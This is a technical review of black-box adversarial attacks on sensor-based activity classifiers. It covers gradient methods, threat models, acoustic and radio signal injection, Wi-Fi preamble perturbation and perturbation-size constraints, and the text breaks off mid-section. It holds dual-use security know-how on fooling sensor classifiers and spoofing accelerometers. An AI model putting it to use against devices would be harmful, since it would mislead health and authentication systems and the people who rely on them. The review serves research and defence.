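# Black-box adversarial attacks on multivariate time-series classifiers in IoT and wearable sensing

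## How a classifier reads sensor signals and how it can be fooled

A multivariate time-series classifier takes several synchronised signals and returns one label. In a phone or smartwatch, the signals come from motion sensors and the label is an activity, such as walking or climbing stairs. In a medical wearable, the label may be a heart rhythm. Similar classifiers run in the Internet of Things (IoT), the everyday objects and buildings that carry networked sensors. An adversarial attack makes a small, computed change to the signals so that the classifier returns the wrong label. The attack is black-box if the attacker works without access to the classifier's internal parameters, as is usually the case when the device belongs to someone else.

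Most of the experiments concern activity recognition, the task of inferring what a person is doing from sensor readings. In the foundational experiments, which date mainly from 2019 to 2023, researchers altered recorded data on a computer rather than the readings of a live device.

### From sensor to label

An accelerometer measures acceleration along three axes, and a gyroscope measures the rate of rotation about them. The device samples each axis at a fixed rate, often 50 times a second (50 Hz), producing one stream of readings, or channel, per axis. Software filters out noise and then cuts the streams into windows, which are fixed-length segments containing all the channels. *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems* (Sah and Ghasemzadeh, 2020) describes the sliding window as the most common method, because it is simple and works in real time. Neighbouring windows often overlap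 by half.

A window is a table of numbers X ∈ ℝⁿˣᵀ with n rows, one per channel, and T columns, one per time step. A window of 2.56 seconds at 50 Hz has 128 time steps, so three accelerometer axes give 128 × 3 = 384 numbers, and adding a gyroscope doubles that to 768. An attacker who controls all the channels can alter any of these numbers independently.

Accelerometers and gyroscopes report in different units, so the software usually rescales the readings before it classifies them. Sah and Ghasemzadeh scaled their data so that the smallest reading became −1 and the largest became 1. A change of 0.1 on that scale is 5% of the full range, or 0.2 g on an accelerometer channel that originally ran from −2 g to 2 g. Readers therefore need to know the scaling to interpret the reported size of an attack.

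Early activity classifiers used hand-made features of each window, such as averages and spreads. A convolutional neural network (CNN) takes the window itself and learns its own features using filters, which are short patterns of weights. In the usual one-dimensional design, a filter eight time steps long on three channels has 24 weights. The network multiplies each weight by the corresponding reading, adds up the products, then moves the filter one time step along and repeats. This produces a new series with high values wherever the signal resembles the filter's pattern. Further layers apply filters to the series from the layer before. The last layer computes one score per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. The class with the highest probability becomes the label.

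Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues (2019) attacked a typical convolutional network in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification*. It has nine convolutional layers in three blocks, with filters 8, 5 and 3 time steps long in each block. It then averages each of the resulting 128 series over time and passes the averages to the softmax layer. Recurrent networks process the time steps in order and carry a memory from one to the next. DeepConvLSTM, a common baseline in activity recognition, puts recurrent layers on top of convolutional ones.

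*HARENA* (Burzer, King and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 neural architectures on 29 activity datasets. A plain CNN, the oldest deep architecture tested, performed best overall, and eight architectures scored within 2.5 points of its average. The convolutional networks in the early attack papers are therefore still a fair stand-in for what a current wearable might run. Even without an attacker, performance in the benchmark fell by a median of 15.0 points on people whose data was not used in training.

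### The datasets

Five public datasets recur in this literature. The last column of the table gives the size of one input. The window lengths are those used by Sah and Ghasemzadeh for UCI HAR and MHEALTH, and by Belkhouja in *New Directions in Robust Time-Series Machine Learning* (2024) for the other three.

| Dataset | People | Activities | Place of the sensors | Channels × time steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
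| UCI HAR | 30 | 6 | phone at the waist | 3 × 128 = 384 |
| MHEALTH | 10 | 12 | chest, right wrist, left ankle | 3 × 128 = 384 |
| WISDM | 36 | 6 | phone in the pocket | 3 × 200 = 600 |
| PAMAP2 | 9 | 18 | wrist, chest, ankle | 36 × 30 = 1,080 |
| Opportunity | 4 | 18 | body, objects, furniture | 107 × 30 = 3,210 |

UCI HAR, listed in the public UCI Machine Learning Repository as *Human Activity Recognition Using Smartphones* (2012), contains recordings of volunteers walking, climbing and descending stairs, sitting, standing and lying down with a Samsung phone strapped to the waist. The dataset includes gyroscope readings, but Sah and Ghasemzadeh used only the accelerometer data. They did the same with *MHEALTH* (2014), from the same repository, which has 23 signals, including two electrocardiogram leads from the chest device. The three MHEALTH devices recorded the same movements at once,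 so researchers can compute an attack on wrist data and try it on a classifier of chest data.

WISDM is the simplest of the five. The WISDM Lab lists about 1.1 million readings, 70% of them from walking and jogging. A copy on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, gives the sampling rate as 20 Hz, so 200 readings cover ten seconds.

The other two datasets have many more channels. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *PAMAP2 Physical Activity Monitoring* (2012) has 52 raw columns, from three motion units and a heart-rate monitor. Each unit has two accelerometers, a gyroscope and a magnetometer, all measuring three axes. That makes twelve motion readings per unit, which matches Belkhouja's 36 channels. In the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *OPPORTUNITY Activity Recognition* (2012), four people made coffee and sandwiches in a mock studio flat with sensors on their bodies,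 on the objects they handled and on doors and drawers. That gave 242 columns, of which Belkhouja used 107. Datasets like these let researchers study what an attacker can do with access to only some of the sensors, a question that hardly arises with three channels.

Results on the same dataset may still be based on different inputs. Burzer and colleagues found that three studies of new architectures used PAMAP2 windows of 1.28, 4 and 5.12 seconds. Belkhouja's 30 time steps would last 0.3 seconds at the original rate of 100 Hz. The field also relies heavily on a few datasets. Of the 16 architectures in the benchmark, 13 had published results on Opportunity and 11 on PAMAP2, and these two datasets have 13 participants in total.

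### Adversarial examples and success rates

Suppose a classifier F gives a window X its correct label y. An adversarial example is a second window, X′ = X + δ, where δ is a small perturbation and F gives X′ a different label. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand, such as "sitting" for a person who is walking. If F distinguishes six activities, five labels count as success for an untargeted attack and only one for a targeted attack.

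Sensors are noisy even without an attack, but an adversarial perturbation is computed to fool the classifier. Sah and Ghasemzadeh note that classifiers mislabel adversarial examples far more often than windows with random noise, even when the random noise is much larger than the perturbation.

The success rate is the share of adversarial examples that achieve the attacker's aim:

success rate = (examples that fool the classifier ÷ all examples tried) × 100%

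An attack's success rate depends on which windows the tester includes. If the tester includes windows that the classifier had already mislabelled, an untargeted attack on a model with 82% accuracy has a success rate of 18% before any readings are changed. Belkhouja avoids this by counting only windows that the classifier originally labelled correctly. Other papers instead report the fall in accuracy, which is a related but different measure.

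### Three measures of size

Researchers mostly define a "small" change using three measures borrowed from work on images. L0 size is the number of values changed. L2 size is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. L∞ size is the largest single difference.

If an attacker adds 0.1 to five of the 384 numbers in the window, the change has an L0 size of 5, an L2 size of √(5 × 0.1²) ≈ 0.22, and an L∞ size of 0.1. If the attacker adds 0.1 to all 384 numbers instead, the L0 size rises to 384 and the L2 size to about 1.96, while the L∞ size stays at 0.1. A limit on L∞ therefore allows an attacker to change every number slightly, while a limit on L0 allows a large change to a few numbers. Researchers disagree about whether any of the three sizes reflects how similar two sensor signals are.

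### Gradient methods

Most attacks on sensor classifiers, including black-box attacks, build on a few methods that need the gradients of some network. A black-box attacker can compute these gradients on their own network.

Engineers train a network by lowering its loss J, a number that is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. They compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's parameters and adjust the parameters accordingly. An attacker holds the parameters fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the input. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy devised for images, uses this gradient in one step:

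x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓJ(x, y) gives, for each value in the window, the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. The method keeps only the sign of each rate and moves every value up or down by the same amount, ε. With ε = 0.1, gradients of 0.8, −0.02 and 0.3 at three readings produce changes of +0.1, −0.1 and +0.1.

This crude rule works because it maximizes the approximate change in loss. For a small perturbation, that change is about Σ gᵢδᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient at value i and δᵢ is the change there. If no δᵢ may exceed ε in size, the sum is greatest when each δᵢ equals ε with the sign of gᵢ, which makes it ε Σ|gᵢ|. All 384 small changes push the loss in the same direction, whereas the effects of random changes of the same size largely cancel out. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the chosen wrong label and subtracts the step, which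 lowers the loss for that label.

FGSM limits the change to each value separately, so ε bounds the L∞ size of the whole change. Belkhouja describes the FGSM attack of Ismail Fawaz and colleagues as bounded in L2, but that attack uses the formula above.

The weakness of FGSM is that it trusts a single gradient, and the gradient changes as the input moves. The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many small steps of size α and recomputes the gradient at each:

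xₖ₊₁ = Clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₖ, y)))

Clipping moves any value more than ε from the original back to that limit. In one set of experiments, Sah and Ghasemzadeh allowed a total change of 0.5 and took 50 steps of 0.01. That total is a quarter of their whole scale, so a change described as "small" can be fairly large. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a general form of the same loop. It usually starts from a random point within the allowed distance, and after each step it returns to the nearest permitted point, whether the limit is on L∞ or L2.

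DeepFool approximates the class boundaries near the current input as linear, takes the shortest step to the nearest one, and repeats both steps until the label changes. It needs no preset ε and tends to find a perturbation with a small L2 norm.

### From images to time series

Szegedy and colleagues first described adversarial examples in 2014, for image-recognition networks. The attack methods FGSM and BIM followed within a few years. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, who introduced BIM, also showed that an adversarial image could still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed. By 2018 another group had altered stop signs so that a network classified them as speed-limit signs.

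Time series attracted little of this attention. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues found just one earlier study, from 2018, in which Oregi and colleagues fooled a nearest-neighbour classifier on one simulated dataset. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues trained the nine-layer network on each of the 85 datasets of the UCR archive, a standard collection of single-channel series. They then perturbed the test series with FGSM and BIM at ε = 0.1, without using the true test labels.

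Accuracy fell on every dataset except a very small one, where the network's accuracy was only 30% before the attack. The average drop was 43.2% under FGSM and 56.89% under BIM. On recordings of engine noise, where the task is to detect a fault, accuracy fell by 57.9% under FGSM and 70.2% under BIM. With a larger ε, BIM reduced accuracy on that dataset almost to zero, while FGSM lost its effect. But FGSM is fast enough to run in real time, which is an advantage for attacking live signals.

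Among the exceptions, short series resisted the attacks best. On a dataset of electricity demand with only 24 values per series, both attacks needed an ε of 0.3 or more. This fits the calculation above, because a shorter input has fewer terms in the sum. It also suggests that windows with hundreds or thousands of values are easier to attack, though single-channel data is not enough to confirm this.

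Ismail Fawaz and colleagues also tested the series they had computed against the first network on a second network with a different architecture, whose gradients they had not used. The second network's accuracy fell by 38.2% under FGSM and 42.8% under BIM. This is the most relevant result for black-box attacks, but both networks had learned from the same training data, which makes the attacker's task easier than it would be against someone else's product.

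In 2020, two groups at Washington State University applied the idea to wearable sensors. Sah and Ghasemzadeh studied whether adversarial examples transfer between people, sensor positions and datasets. Belkhouja and Doppa studied inputs with many channels and the limits that real sensor systems place on an attacker. Their work became a chapter of Belkhouja's dissertation.

Since then, research has expanded to more signals and purposes. *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (2025) evaluates the robustness of systems that sense people through their effect on Wi-Fi signals. Some recent work uses adversarial attacks to protect the privacy of the person being sensed. *Privacy on the Fly* (2025) does this for phone sensor data, and *Zero-Knowledge Remote Adversarial Attack against Wi-Fi-based Human Activity Recognition for Privacy Protection* (2026) does it for Wi-Fi sensing. Chathoth and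 Lee (2025), in *Dynamic Black-box Backdoor Attacks on IoT Sensory Data*, use "black-box adversarial attack" for a backdoor, in which the attacker corrupts the training data so that a hidden trigger later produces a wrong label. An adversarial example, as defined above, does not require tampering with the classifier's training.

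## What an attacker can see, query and change

A black-box attacker lacks the target model's parameters and gradients but may have other kinds of access. Six abilities matter when attacking a sensor system: seeing the model's scores, seeing its labels, sending it queries, holding data similar to its training data, reading the live signal, and altering that signal. An attacker can have some of these without the others. One may send thousands of windows to a cloud service and read back its probabilities, while another may stand across the room from a smartwatch and never see its output. Someone who intercepts a radio link may be able to read every value but change none, and someone with a loudspeaker can disturb an accelerometer without seeing its readings.

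### Levels of access

Researchers usually rank attackers by what they know about the model and what answers they get from it. Kurniawan, Putra and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Adversarial Attacks on Time Series and Reinforcement Learning Systems*, reviewed 127 papers and distinguished these levels, from the strongest attacker to the weakest:

| Level | Knowledge of the target model | Answer to a query |
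|---|---|---|
| White-box | architecture, parameters, gradients | everything the model computes |
| Grey-box | the architecture, or a related model trained on similar data | varies |
| Black-box, score access | none | a probability for each class |
| Black-box, label-only access | none | the predicted class |
| No-box | none | no queries |

Scores are much more useful to an attacker than labels. Suppose the target model gives a window a probability of 0.62 for walking and 0.35 for climbing stairs. The attacker alters a few readings, and the probabilities move to 0.57 and 0.40. An attacker who can see these scores knows the change helped and continues in the same direction. If the model returns only labels, the attacker sees "walking" both times and learns little until the label changes.

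According to Kurniawan and colleagues, the network connection, the wearable's battery, and a cloud service's limits on how often users may call it can also restrict the number of queries. Attackers who cannot send any queries must rely on general knowledge of the signals. In the survey's example, Lu and colleagues targeted classifiers of skeleton data, which are the positions of a person's joints over time. They learned how people naturally move from public motion-capture recordings and used that knowledge to compute adversarial examples without any contact with the target model.

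### What different papers mean by "black-box"

Papers do not apply these levels consistently. *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series* (Karim, Majumdar and Darabi, 2019) describes a black-box attacker in two different ways. In the introduction, the attacker knows the target model's architecture and training procedure, which Kurniawan and colleagues would call grey-box access. The methods section allows the attacker only predicted labels, without access to the model or its training data.

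The experiments follow the stricter rule. For each of 42 single-channel datasets, the attacker had half of the test portion without its true labels, and asked the target model to label it once. Karim and colleagues withheld the true labels because, they argue, sensor recordings are harder to label than photographs, since a layperson often cannot tell the classes apart. The attacker's data still came from the same collection as the training data, so it resembled the training data more closely than a stranger's recordings would.

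Belkhouja's black-box attacker can ask for the label of any input, with no stated limit on requests. The attacker can also gather data by eavesdropping on the target system or buying similar sensors, and then train a substitute model on it. Taken literally, the table's grey-box level includes anyone who has a related model trained on similar data, so it covers this attack and many others described as black-box.

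Chathoth and Lee also describe label-only access, but their attack needs many queries. The attacker trains a small network, the generator, to produce a perturbation for each window, and sends altered windows to the target model at each training step. In the main experiment on UCI HAR, the generator made 200 passes through 70% of the 7,352 training windows, which takes about a million queries. A device that classifies one window every 1.28 seconds would need 15 days to answer them. The attack still worked with 2% of the training data, which would reduce the total to about 29,000 queries, or ten hours.

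Labels alone may also be insufficient for this attack. The published procedure trains the generator by backpropagation on a loss that depends on the target model's output. This requires the target model's gradients or an estimate of them, and a label provides neither. The experiments may therefore have used more access than the threat model allows.

*Zero-Knowledge Remote Adversarial Attack against Wi-Fi-based Human Activity Recognition for Privacy Protection* presents GRAW, an attack that sends no queries and assumes no knowledge of the target's window length, its sampling rate or when a window begins. "Zero knowledge" refers only to the target, because the attacker still needs labelled recordings of the activities to train a substitute model.

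The same paper compares what earlier attacks on Wi-Fi sensing required, and lists WiCAM as needing the target's classifier and its exact input. The vocabulary is unsettled, though, and *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025), a survey of radio sensing, describes WiCAM as black-box because its designers computed the perturbations on a stand-in network.

Kurniawan and colleagues rated each of the 127 papers they reviewed from 1 to 3 for how realistic its assumed attacker was. The average was 1.7, the lowest of their four quality scores, and they report that most studies assumed white-box access. Readers can therefore learn little from a success rate unless they know what the experimenters let the attacker do.

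### What training data is worth

Chathoth and Lee measured how much an attacker gains from having the target model's training data. In their main experiments, they trained the attacker's generator and the target model on the same data. They then repeated the attack with separate data for each, which is closer to an outsider's position.

On UCI HAR, an attacker without the training data could still fool the classifier but needed a far larger change to the input. The success rate was 97% with shared data and 96% when the attacker had a separate tenth of the dataset, but the average change to each value rose from 0.09 to 0.74. In the same study, random noise with an average change of only 0.5 had a success rate of 67% on this dataset.

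Gait recognition was harder to attack. The attack succeeded 54% of the time when the attacker held a separate 10% of the data, and 81% of the time when the attacker held 70%. Because 20% was always reserved for testing, the target model's share fell from 70% to 10% as the attacker's grew, so some of the increase may come from a weaker target.

### Constraints on attacking a live sensor system

Knowing the model does not help an attacker who cannot change the signal in time. In a 2020 study reprinted in Belkhouja's dissertation, Belkhouja and Doppa list three properties of sensor systems that limit an attack.

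Sensors have little computing power, so an attacker who takes one over cannot expect it to compute gradients. The sensor may still be able to add a stored pattern to its readings.

Sensors are scattered and work independently, and the collected data may not reveal which device produced which channel. Controlling all the sensors would be tedious or nearly impossible, so Belkhouja and Doppa assume that a realistic attacker can reach only some of the channels.

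Finally, the system works in real time, which is the most serious obstacle for an input-specific attack because the attacker must have the signal before the classifier does. FGSM, for example, needs the gradient for the whole window. If a watch transmits each reading as it takes it, and the classifier uses windows of 128 time steps at 50 Hz, the attacker doesn't have the whole window until about 2.5 seconds after the first reading. By then the earlier readings have already gone to the classifier.

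Belkhouja and Doppa conclude that input-specific attacks can target only systems that store their data. The attacker copies a stored recording, computes a perturbation for it and submits the altered version. For live systems, they use a universal perturbation, which the attacker computes in advance and adds to the incoming sensor data.

Later work suggests that this conclusion is slightly too strong, because a short buffer can replace long-term storage. Chathoth and Lee place their generator on the user's side to alter each complete window before the device uploads it. GRAW perturbs the signal before a window is complete, using a small network that takes only the five most recent measurements as input, or about a tenth of a second at 50 Hz. The network was trained to imitate perturbations computed for full recordings with a substitute model. Each new perturbation took 0.6 milliseconds to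 produce, well within the 20 milliseconds between measurements.

An attacker who alters the stream before the software divides it into windows may also not know where each window begins. If neighbouring windows overlap by half, each reading belongs to two windows, so a change computed for the second half of one window also appears in the first half of the next, where it may have a different effect. Experiments that perturb ready-made windows from a dataset avoid both problems.

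### Altering readings at the sensor

Attackers can interfere with a sensor reading before the device digitizes it. An accelerometer contains a tiny mass on springs and measures how far the mass moves. Sound waves can also move the mass, so the sensor reports the sum of the real acceleration and a false one. In *WALNUT*, Trippel, Weisse and colleagues (2017) tested 20 accelerometer models from five manufacturers with sound from a nearby speaker. They assumed the attacker could not touch the device or read its data but could study an identical device beforehand.

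Well-designed electronics remove such interference before the sensor reports a value, but in many models a filter let some of it through or an amplifier distorted it into a steady false reading. The experimenters could bias the output of 75% of the models through the faulty filters and control the output of 65% through the faulty amplifiers. To show how finely they could shape a signal, they made sensor output trace the word "WALNUT".

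They also caused errors in complete products. A Fitbit lying still counted 2,100 steps in about 40 minutes, enough to earn points in a rewards programme. A phone playing a sound file disturbed its own accelerometer, and an app that steered a toy car by the phone's tilt responded to the false readings. Neither product relied on a neural classifier in these tests. A step counter responds to almost any strong rhythmic movement, whereas an adversarial example needs a particular value at each time step.

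That is much harder, and the evidence on precision is mixed. Using the filter flaw, Trippel and colleagues could hold a chosen signal for only one or two seconds on digital sensors, because the sampling times drifted, but for up to 30 seconds on some analogue sensors. The amplifier flaw gave them control for as long as the sound lasted, but they demonstrated this on only one axis. Of two phone models they tested with the same accelerometer, one responded on two axes and the other on only one.

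*Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) leaves open whether sound can precisely control all three axes of a motion sensor at once, or do so for longer periods. *Injected and Delivered* (2018) notes that the biasing attacks in *WALNUT* used exposed sensors on a circuit board, where the experimenters could follow the sampling and the data. It tested sensors inside finished devices instead. Sound affected 23 of 25 devices, and 17 of them allowed some control of the systems that relied on the sensor. *Siren Song* (2025) applied acoustic interference to extended-reality headsets, which use motion sensors to track the position of the wearer's head. Its attacks also corrupted sensor readings and the quantities computed from them, but did not steer an activity classifier.

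Researchers have not combined acoustic interference with adversarial examples. Kurniawan and colleagues reviewed papers through the end of 2025 and found no physical demonstration of an adversarial attack on a wearable motion-sensor classifier. An attacker using sound would have to produce the right small changes on several axes, timed to match a movement that the attacker cannot observe.

### Altering signals from the body

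Electrodes on the skin are more exposed to radio interference because they carry very weak voltages. According to *Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Differential Signaling* (2022), Kune and colleagues used electromagnetic signals to alter electrocardiogram (ECG) measurements and made implanted heart devices deliver inappropriate shocks. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026) describes a similar attack on headsets that record brain activity. From about three metres away and through walls, the attackers overrode the wearer's signals in a virtual keyboard, a drone controller and a meditation program. Neither case is an adversarial example in the sense used here, because overriding a signal completely requires no knowledge of how a classifier responds to small changes.

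Two other experiments do combine a computed signal with a classifier. In *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals* (2021), the experimenters recorded a healthy participant's heart in 120-second trials and used hardware to inject computed heartbeats 40 times per trial. The recording was then filtered and divided into beats as usual before it reached a trained classifier, and the injected beats still changed the classifier's output. The injection took place during a live measurement, but the attacker had hardware in the measuring set-up, which is a strong form of access.

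*Radio Adversarial Attacks on EMG-based Gesture Recognition Networks* (2025) describes an attack that works without physical contact. It combines adversarial examples with radio injection to mislead a neural network that recognises hand gestures from muscle signals. But the attack is white-box, so the attacker must already know the network's internals.

### Attacks on Wi-Fi sensing

The best physical evidence for black-box attacks comes from Wi-Fi sensing, which uses no sensor on the body. A Wi-Fi device compares the preamble it receives in each packet with the known preamble that was sent. The difference, called channel state information (CSI), describes how the signal travelled through the room. A person's movement changes the CSI, and a neural network can learn to recognise activities from the resulting time series.

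An attacker who controls the transmitter can alter the preamble, which makes the receiver miscalculate the CSI. This changes the classifier's input without any access to the receiving device. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* describes a shift from early physical attacks, which jammed the Wi-Fi signal, to computed perturbations in the preamble. Kurniawan and colleagues report that one such perturbation attack, by Li and colleagues, succeeded 90.47% of the time against activity recognition and 83.83% of the time against a system that identifies people.

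GRAW extends this to an attacker who knows nothing about the target. The paper tests it on recordings against seven classifiers, then in live transmissions of altered preambles from software-defined radios, which give full control of the signal. The live attack cut the classifier's accuracy by more than half, while 99.7% of data packets still arrived intact. The paper calls this relative fall in accuracy a "success ratio", which differs from the share of windows that change label. A slightly stronger perturbation reduced accuracy to chance level.

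These perturbations were small enough to keep the Wi-Fi connection working, but they were not small relative to the signal. In the test with 99.7% of packets intact, the perturbation was 4 decibels weaker than the preamble, or about 63% of its amplitude by the usual conversion. Ordinary Wi-Fi chips do not let software alter the preamble, so a real deployment would need the manufacturer's cooperation. That may be acceptable for the intended use as a privacy tool, but it is a serious barrier for a hostile attacker.

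Radio waves travel the same way in both directions, so a Wi-Fi router can use a packet it receives to estimate what the other device will measure, provided the two exchange packets quickly enough. This lets the attacker read nearly the same signal as the target. Someone playing sound at a smartwatch cannot observe the wearer's movements in this way, which may help explain why there are physical attacks on Wi-Fi classifiers but no equivalent attacks on wearables.

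Kurniawan and colleagues give success rates of 85–98% for digital attacks and 70–97% for physical ones, with the physical results covering only Wi-Fi and radar. The two ranges are not directly comparable, because the highest physical figure matches an attack that falsified a radar's distance measurements rather than changing a class label. *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* tests attacks on recorded data but requires perturbations to preserve the correlations across time, space and frequency found in real Wi-Fi signals.

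### On the link, on the phone and in storage

An attacker with enough access can change a digitized reading by an exact amount. Belkhouja and Doppa suggest that an attacker could jam a wireless sensor and pose as it, or induce faults in a sensor to gain access. They cite these as known threats and did not carry them out.

Experiments on recorded data are a fair model of an attacker who already controls the phone, the app or the stored files. Chathoth and Lee assume such an attacker, who intercepts the data before it goes to a cloud service. In their example, the attacker alters the readings so that a gait-recognition service accepts anyone as the authorised user. The device's owner could also be the attacker, since rewards programmes like the one in the Fitbit test give people a reason to falsify their own data.

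An attacker who can write any value could replace a window of walking with an old recording of sitting, without computing a perturbation. A small adversarial change is worth the effort mainly if someone checks the signal or if the attacker can reach only part of it. The high success rates from recorded data therefore apply most directly to attackers with full control of the data, who may not need the method.

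### Evasion and backdoors

All the attacks on classifiers described so far are evasion attacks, in which the attacker changes the input to a model that is already trained. A poisoning attack instead corrupts the training data. Kurniawan and colleagues cite an example from wearables in which attackers swapped activity labels during data collection, which degraded several kinds of classifier. A backdoor attack is a poisoning attack that plants a hidden trigger.

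*Dynamic Black-box Backdoor Attacks on IoT Sensory Data* describes an evasion attack, despite its title. Chathoth and Lee define backdoors in the same way, but they trained their target models on clean data and never modified them. Their "trigger" is a perturbation that the generator computes for each new window, so the attack is input-specific. It is also targeted in the main experiments.

Activation clustering, which looks for unusual groups in a network's internal responses, and pruning, which removes parts of the network, are common defences against backdoors. Neither stopped the attack in tests. But the target models had no planted backdoors, so the tests are weak evidence of how well either method works against real ones.

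## When a change to a sensor signal counts as small

In image research, a change counts as small if a person looking at the picture does not notice it. The picture then still shows what it showed before, so the classifier's new label is an error, and nobody has a reason to suspect tampering. Limits on the L2 or L∞ size of the change are rough substitutes for this test. They work fairly well for photographs because the texture of natural images hides fine noise, as Tamura, Iwana and Lee (2026) explain in *Adversarial Attacks on Online Handwriting using Salience-based Temporal Editing*.

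People rarely inspect sensor traces, such as a watch's accelerometer windows, before a classifier processes them, and Karim and colleagues noted that a layperson often could not tell the classes apart anyway. When people do look at a trace, they notice changes more easily than in a photograph. In *TSFool*, Wang, Du and colleagues changed a single value by 37.72% in a photograph and in an electrocardiogram (ECG) series. The change causes an obvious spike in the ECG, while the altered pixel is hard to find.

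For sensor signals, keeping the true label and escaping notice are separate requirements. If an attacker turns a recording of walking into a convincing recording of sitting, the person was still walking, but no classifier could tell that from the readings, so the attack does not reveal a flaw in the model.

### Perturbations larger than the gap between classes

In *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features*, Belkhouja and Doppa (2022) argue that limiting a perturbation's L2 or L∞ norm does not guarantee that the signal keeps its true label. They found that some series from different classes in the Chlorine Concentration dataset, which has one channel of 166 values, are no more than 0.3 apart in L2 distance, and that FGSM with ε = 0.3 moved series by about 0.3 on average.

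They found the same problem with L∞ size on HAPT, a six-channel phone dataset with 12 activities and changes of posture. The Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack, which searches for a very small change that produces the wrong label, altered at least one value by 1.5 or more in several windows, yet many pairs of HAPT windows from different classes differ by less than 1.5 at every reading. *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain* (Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa, 2022) reports that WISDM has windows from different classes within an L2 distance of 2 of each other, while FGSM and PGD needed an ε of at least 2 to succeed on more than 70% of windows.

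The Chlorine Concentration figure is consistent with a version of FGSM in which ε limits the L2 norm of the whole change. The sign formula given earlier would move each of the 166 values by 0.3, giving an L2 norm of about 3.9 and making the comparison look even worse.

Distance alone does not show that a signal has changed class. Two series can each lie 0.3 from the original and still be 0.6 apart, if they lie on opposite sides of it. A perturbation needs the right direction as well as enough length to turn a walking window into a real sitting window, and an attacker who follows the classifier's gradient has no reason to take that direction. The comparison also uses the closest pairs of classes, which in activity data are probably pairs such as sitting and standing, since both produce nearly flat traces. The finding therefore shows that a limit on L2 or L∞ distance cannot guarantee that a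 signal keeps its true label, but not how many adversarial examples have actually changed class.

*TSFool* measures an altered signal against the classes directly. Its "Camouflage Coefficient" is

C = (‖X′ − m₁‖ ÷ d₁) ÷ (‖X′ − m₂‖ ÷ d₂)

where m₁ is the average of all series in the original class, d₁ is the typical distance of those series from their average, and m₂ and d₂ are the same quantities for the wrong class. A value below 1 means that the altered signal is still relatively closer to its original class. The hard case is a class whose members are out of step with each other. Walking windows that start at different points in the stride average out to something close to a flat line, so the distance to that average says little about whether a window looks like walking.

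### Few changed values

Ding, Zhang and colleagues, in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Time Series Classification*, favour limiting a perturbation's L0 size, the number of values it changes, because this lets an attacker make useful changes while keeping the L2 size low. They tested this on UWave, a dataset of arm gestures in which each recording has three accelerometer channels and 315 time steps, or 945 values. A perturbation needed an L2 size below 0.08 to escape a detector, and limiting L2 size cut the attack's success rate from 48.7% to 18.5%.

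Changing one value in 50, instead of all of them, helps the attacker by allowing each change to be about seven times larger at the same L2 size. They calculate a factor of 50, which is too high because L2 size grows with the square root of the number of equal changes. At an L2 size of 0.08, the permitted change per value rises from about 0.0026 to 0.018.

The spike in the ECG series has the smallest possible L0 size, yet anyone reading the trace would see it. An L0 limit therefore needs a separate limit on the size of each change. BlackTreeS, the L0-based attack by Ding and colleagues, imposes both.

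### Smoothness

Limbs have mass and cannot reverse direction at every time step, so neighbouring readings from a motion sensor are usually similar. A perturbation is smooth if neighbouring time steps receive similar changes. One simple measure of its roughness is

Σ (δₜ₊₁ − δₜ)²

where δₜ is the change at time step t. L0, L2 and L∞ sizes miss roughness completely, because they do not depend on the order of the changes.

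Rough perturbations are visible in online handwriting, which a device records as the moving coordinates of a pen tip. Tamura and colleagues found that FGSM, BIM and PGD made the strokes jitter, even with small L∞ limits. One attack they tested smooths the gradient over time, but its strokes still jittered, probably because it then keeps only the sign of the smoothed gradient, so the perturbation jumps wherever the sign changes.

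A smooth change can still alter the true label. An accelerometer at rest measures gravity, so a constant offset on each axis can look exactly like a phone held at a different angle, and that angle may distinguish standing from lying down. Trippel and colleagues used sound to produce a steady false reading of this kind. Real signals also have abrupt features, such as the peak when a heel hits the ground, and a strict smoothness rule would flag a natural shift in that peak as suspicious.

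### Preserved statistics

Belkhouja and Doppa propose limiting the change in a window's summary statistics. Their method is TSA-STAT, short for Time-Series Attacks via STATistical Features. For every chosen statistic Sᵢ, an altered window X′ must satisfy

‖Sᵢ(X′) − Sᵢ(X)‖∞ ≤ εᵢ

Each statistic has one value per channel, and the norm is the largest change in any channel. If εᵢ is 0.05 for the mean, no channel's mean may change by more than 0.05.

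Belkhouja and Doppa narrowed nine candidate statistics to four: the mean, the standard deviation, the root mean square, and either skewness, which measures lopsidedness, or kurtosis, which measures the weight of extreme values. They kept those that the optimiser could hold steady on part of the WISDM data. This criterion is practical, but it does not test whether the statistics distinguish one activity from another.

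The four statistics restrict the attacker very little. The square of the root mean square is the sum of the squares of the mean and standard deviation, so the four impose only three independent conditions on the 200 readings of each WISDM channel. None of them depends on the order of the readings, so an attacker could shuffle a channel at random, turning the regular rhythm of walking into noise, without changing any of them. Autocorrelation, which does depend on order, was among the nine candidates but not the final four.

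Belkhouja and Doppa present t-SNE plots in which TSA-STAT examples usually lie closer to their originals than PGD examples do. This is weak evidence of similarity, because t-SNE distorts distances when it reduces many dimensions to two. They also found that retraining classifiers on FGSM, PGD or CW examples lowered accuracy on clean data, while retraining on TSA-STAT examples did not. Wrong labels on some of the FGSM, PGD and CW examples would explain the drop, but adversarial training often lowers accuracy even when the labels are right.

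### The polynomial attack and its results

TSA-STAT also changes how the attacker alters a window. Instead of adding a perturbation, it applies a polynomial to the readings:

X′ = a₀ + a₁X + a₂X² + … + a_d X^d

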